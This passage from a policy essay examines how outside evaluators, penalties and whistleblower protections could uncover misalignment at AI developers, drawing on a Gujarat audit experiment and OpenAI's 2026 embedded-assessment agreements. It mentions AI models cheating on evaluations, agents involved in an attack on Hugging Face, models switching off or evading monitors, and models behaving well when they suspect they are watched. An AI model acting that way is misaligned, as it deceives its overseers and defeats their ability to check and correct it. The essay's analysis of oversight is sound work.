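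Anthropic had a reason to distrust that arrangement. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the Trump administration barred the company from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. An official who can halt a model without much evidence can also use the threat to punish a company he dislikes. Wiblin accepted this concern but thought it was a reason to leave the power with the states, or at least to let state attorneys general bring cases in the same Washington court.

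The draft would instead override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Cimino said Congress should override state laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard, and he promised to revise the language so that states kept an important role. He said the draft already left state law on liability, whistleblowers and children's safety in place. Keeping liability matters for the incentive to look because it is the only part of the scheme that would still cost a developer money for a problem the developer never found.

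Anthropic's draft is one of several federal proposals. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with a clause that would have stopped states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revised version was not yet public.

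Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. It isn't clear what they will do about AI, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

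## Outside evaluators and staff who speak up

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client to someone more lenient. AI developers also choose most of the outsiders who test their models. An experiment that changed the arrangement in Gujarat is therefore a useful guide to whether outsiders can search for misalignment that developers have reason not to look for.

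### Auditors that factories could not choose

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit under the old system. They estimated that measuring a textile plant's pollution properly cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. This happened even though a factory that filed no audit risked closure, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

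The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to file these audits. They randomly put about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

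Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a factory's pollution as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just under it. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them, so the difference came from the terms of the job. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among the factories under the new rules, and the dirtiest ones had cut the most. These factories had the most to fear, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings.

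The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories still chose their auditors, repeat visits would do less, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business. The new rules had no clear effect on the share of factories that filed an audit, which was roughly 70% in both groups. The auditors also had well-established instruments for measuring smoke and wastewater, while nobody has an equally reliable instrument for measuring a model's tendencies.

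In a parallel experiment, the researchers used retired staff of the regulator to raise the number of government inspections from about two a year to four. According to the preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for the experiment's funder, inspectors cited more violations but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from any real penalty.

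### Why outside testing and penalties need each other

In the earlier example, heavier punishment for knowingly releasing a misaligned model had no effect on a developer that skipped the test. If a central fund paid an independent evaluator to run the same test on every model, the punishment would apply to any developer that released a model after a bad result. A penalty above $200 million, the cost of a delay, would then lead even a developer that expected to pay no damages to delay the release. With such a penalty, the expected cost to society falls from $500 million to $121 million. Similarly, Gujarat's regulator could already cut off a factory's electricity, and factories took this threat more seriously once the regulator had accurate information.

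The developer can still recover much of what it lost if it decides what the evaluator sees. Suppose it narrows the evaluator's access so that the test catches 20% of misaligned models instead of 80%. If the developer pays for 2% of the harm, this saves it $6 million on average, because it faces fewer delays, and costs society another $288 million.

An evaluator that refuses the developer's money still needs permission to test the next model, and a harsh report could lose it that permission. An AI developer can therefore control an evaluator through access, as a factory in Gujarat controlled its auditor through the fee. Random assignment removed the factory's control because the auditor's next job no longer depended on the client. Nobody randomly assigns evaluators to AI developers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which takes some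 of the choice away from the company's managers, but the trust is part of the company.

### From testing finished models to working inside

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release, under terms the developer wrote. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with them. Evaluators signed confidentiality agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The contracts also classed an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all of the evaluators, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

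These terms did not block all unfavorable findings. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and that post explained why the model's cheating had prevented METR from measuring the model. But readers of such a post can't tell what an evaluator left out because it expected the developer to refuse approval.

METR got deeper access for a study of several developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participants let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each participant a private report, and each decided which of its own secrets could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals instead of waiting for a release, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping a model internal.

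After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, investigate on its premises. Mother Jones reports that they had two days at first and returned twice, for a total of six days. They had to reconstruct events from May to July, and there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI gave these investigators more access than it had given earlier testers, but in six days three people can establish only roughly what happened and little about what else might have happened.

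Apollo Research concluded from the attack that evaluators needed the same access as employees. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published on September 29, points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack, which happened much earlier in development. A model may also do its worst damage while only the developer's staff are using it. The danger depends partly on the company's habits, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how people respond to an alarm. Someone who only sends questions to a finished model can see none of this.

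By then the two leading developers had promised something close to this. In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff. On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, describing the access as "employee-like". Anthropic's pledge went well beyond its scaling policy, which requires outside review of a Risk Report only in rare circumstances. In October, METR proposed a way for outsiders to assess the alignment of a developer's models, by broadly surveying the models' misbehavior and the worst that the developer's agents could plausibly do. Ideally, the evaluators would have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

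### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's evaluators have published many of the conditions they accepted, so readers can compare the company's pledge with what followed. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them, METR and Apollo, had tested its models before. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside them.

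| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI may redact |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of that run's saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
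| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment evaluations are, and what they miss | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many past transcripts, safety documents | A report on released models only, which OpenAI may redact |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's new terms for evaluating OpenAI's models are much better than the old ones. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, but it says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its researchers will now work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that they can read training transcripts, including the model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and question versions of a model saved during training. Following a behavior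 through training may show them what the developer rewarded, which no test of the finished model can show.

The scope is still narrow. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed. The Hugging Face attack began in tests of models' hacking ability, so a review of a single training run could miss a similar attack. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which may be the most serious omission. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' reasoning but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. An outsider could have found that gap by asking which runs the software covered, without testing any model.

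OpenAI also chose all four groups, and it must approve each Transluce employee who works there. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI can screen these employees for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and supplies devices and workspace. Thezvi thought Goodfire's work looked like a contractor's, but also cited a report in The Information that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire probably cares about its independence if it refused that much money, but its assessment is still designed mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

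### Who may talk to whom

The limits on conversations with staff matter most for willful blindness, because evaluators can learn of a suspicion that nobody wrote down only from someone who holds it. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who believes that her manager cancelled a test to avoid the result could therefore raise it with Apollo only with OpenAI's knowledge, and she might well say nothing.

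Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, whose researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That is a large gap, because an engineer is more likely to tell a colleague in a message that a model "probably does this everywhere" than to write it in a safety document.

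Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which OpenAI calls an attestation. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be mistaken and a published rumor is hard to correct. It also requires someone at OpenAI to read a specific claim, find out whether it is true, and confirm it or refuse. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

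### Redactions and refusals

Under its 2025 contracts, OpenAI could stop an evaluator from publishing at all. Under the new agreements, it can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Transluce controls its own report apart from such redactions and a ban on publishing anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users and the released models do not, it can publish only the finding about the released models.

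Transluce will, however, give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee's members could then hardly claim that they did not know, and the report would be strong evidence in a *Caremark* suit of what they had been told.

The right to report refusals may matter more than any of the access. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Outsiders usually can't tell why a test is missing, but a published refusal shows that an outsider asked to examine something specific and someone at the company said no. The refusal alone doesn't prove that person suspected anything, and companies have honest reasons to refuse, but it gives a court or a journalist a decision to investigate.

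Apollo has already used this right. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that this might leave the team unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. If that happens, Apollo's report will contain no finding of misalignment, but its readers will know that the limited access is the reason. Pentalpha's lawyer could not give such a warning, because he did not know what his client had withheld.

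### Does this meet the promise?

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Thezvi noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. He still welcomed them as a first step, because OpenAI had chosen credible partners and acted voluntarily. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the groups could investigate and had given each of them different terms.

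OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who runs its work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools its researchers use. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

The evaluators don't claim to have employee-level access. Transluce writes that its terms are "not comparable" to that level of access, and describes the pilot as a first step toward a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access. Apollo also called its pilot a first step. These groups have an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI, but they published the conditions that critics then used against the company.

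Some of the limits would be sensible under any arrangement. An evaluator with employee-level access at several developers would know all their secrets and could accidentally pass them on. OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the same week. Attorney General Rob Bonta counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control. Anything an assessor publishes could become evidence in such a case, so a company's lawyers would prefer a narrow scope even if its researchers wanted a wide one. Meta's lawyers may have discouraged research on its users for the same reason.

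### Three dismissals

An outside evaluator can read every transcript a developer keeps and still not learn that the developer cancelled a test. Some staff will know, but they can lose their jobs or shares for saying so. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticize the company. After journalists reported this, OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements and said it had never taken away anyone's equity, according to NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*.

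The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter that asked for a "right to warn" the public. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with companies, regulators and independent organizations, and an end to retaliation. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting 'Right to Warn'* reports that every current OpenAI employee who signed did so anonymously.

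On October 1, 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were the first two names on the 2025 paper that urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI accused the three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, including by sharing some with an outside safety group.

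In an open letter, the three replied that they had worked within the norms of the time and had dealt with outsiders in coordination with executives and board members. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that they denied being the source for The Information's article on Astra's design. They asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as a "pretext" for abandoning its plans for embedded evaluators. They also said the company's public handling of the matter could make their former colleagues afraid to speak.

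OpenAI denies that safety concerns played any part in the researchers' dismissal. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a research manager wrote to staff that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusation, so outsiders cannot judge it. Both accounts could be true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that their colleagues routinely ignored, and OpenAI may have enforced it for reasons unrelated to their views on safety.

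The effect on remaining staff doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Wang wrote that the message to them was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next. If they believe her, they will share less with outsiders and perhaps write less down. GM's staff stopped taking notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers had forbidden it, though the lawyers may never have done so. Employees who guess at what is dangerous to say can keep a company ignorant even if no manager intends it.

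The dismissals also make the new agreements harder to use. OpenAI dismissed three people over contact with an outside safety group, and six weeks later it invited four such groups in and gave them lists of employees they could talk to. Official permission makes talking safer for the employees on those lists, but everyone else has recently seen that people can be dismissed for talking without it.

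### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so few people knew more about what the company's tests had found and how it described the results. Thezvi quotes at length from Robinson's essay explaining his decision.

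Robinson's main complaint was about culture. He wrote that AI companies needed to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation or nuclear safety. His complaint describes negligence more than willful blindness, because a team without such experience may not know which questions to ask. The events of June and July fit his description, since several people at OpenAI each noticed part of the problem but no procedure combined what they had noticed.

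Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research there, regretted having helped to spread the idea of *iterative deployment*, which holds that developers should release models step by step and learn from how people use them. He did not object to learning from experience, but thought the phrase had become an excuse to ship products with flaws that the company already knew about. That would be recklessness, and searching harder for flaws would not fix it. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, answered that iterative deployment had been a massive success, and that if models are now too dangerous to scale much further, companies will have learned this through iterative deployment.

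### What the law protects

California's SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

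The quarterly briefing makes it more likely that engineers' suspicions reach the people who control the testing budget. Once the directors' papers include an engineer's report that a model switches off monitors, the directors cannot claim that nobody told them.

SB 53's protection has gaps that matter for willful blindness. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so the law would not protect an employee who took a concern to METR or Apollo without permission. Its high threshold for a catastrophic risk also excludes most of the misbehavior that developers have published. An employee who knows only that a manager cancelled a test has no specific danger to report, because the test would have produced the evidence. If the developer's published framework promised that test, the cancellation may itself break the law, which gives the employee something to report. Employees can therefore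 safely report less when the framework is vague.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI Act to the authorities and, under some conditions, people who go to the press. American securities law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it now covers Anthropic's employees. If Anthropic told investors that its models *might* sabotage its research, an employee who knew that one already had could report it under that law. None of these laws helps an employee who has only a vague concern and wants to discuss it with a colleague at an outside lab who might understand it better. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say the company encouraged such conversations until the autumn.

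### What outside eyes cannot fix

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day. The engineers who repeated the readings partly solved that problem by arriving unannounced. An evaluator can't surprise an AI model in the same way, because the test itself may contain clues that it is a test. Employee-level access doesn't remove those clues, but it helps evaluators rely less on tests by letting them read what models did during training and in ordinary work inside the company, where there is no artificial scenario to recognize. Apollo's pilot covers both training and internal work. But a model that suspects people are always watching its work could behave well there too.

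Evaluators who read transcripts also depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Apollo asks whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable at all. If future models reason more without writing, outsiders will learn less from the same access. Goodfire's methods for examining a model's internal activity could eventually make up for some of this loss, but they are immature.

The people who search for misalignment admit that their methods are weak. Greenblatt said after the Hugging Face investigation that there were no good approaches for understanding what AI systems are doing and aiming at when many agents work together. Robinson told an interviewer that alignment is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, because the obstacle is that "we don't know how", not a shortage of money or effort. Independent evaluators would be more likely to run the best available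 tests and report the results honestly, but they would be limited by the same methods.

Outsiders also can't make a developer act on what they find. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because a regulator with enforcement powers read the audits, and doubling inspections did little where penalties were unlikely. OpenAI's agreements are voluntary, and none of the four groups can delay a release. If Apollo reports in the spring of 2027 that a model has been evading its monitors, OpenAI's managers and board will decide how to respond.
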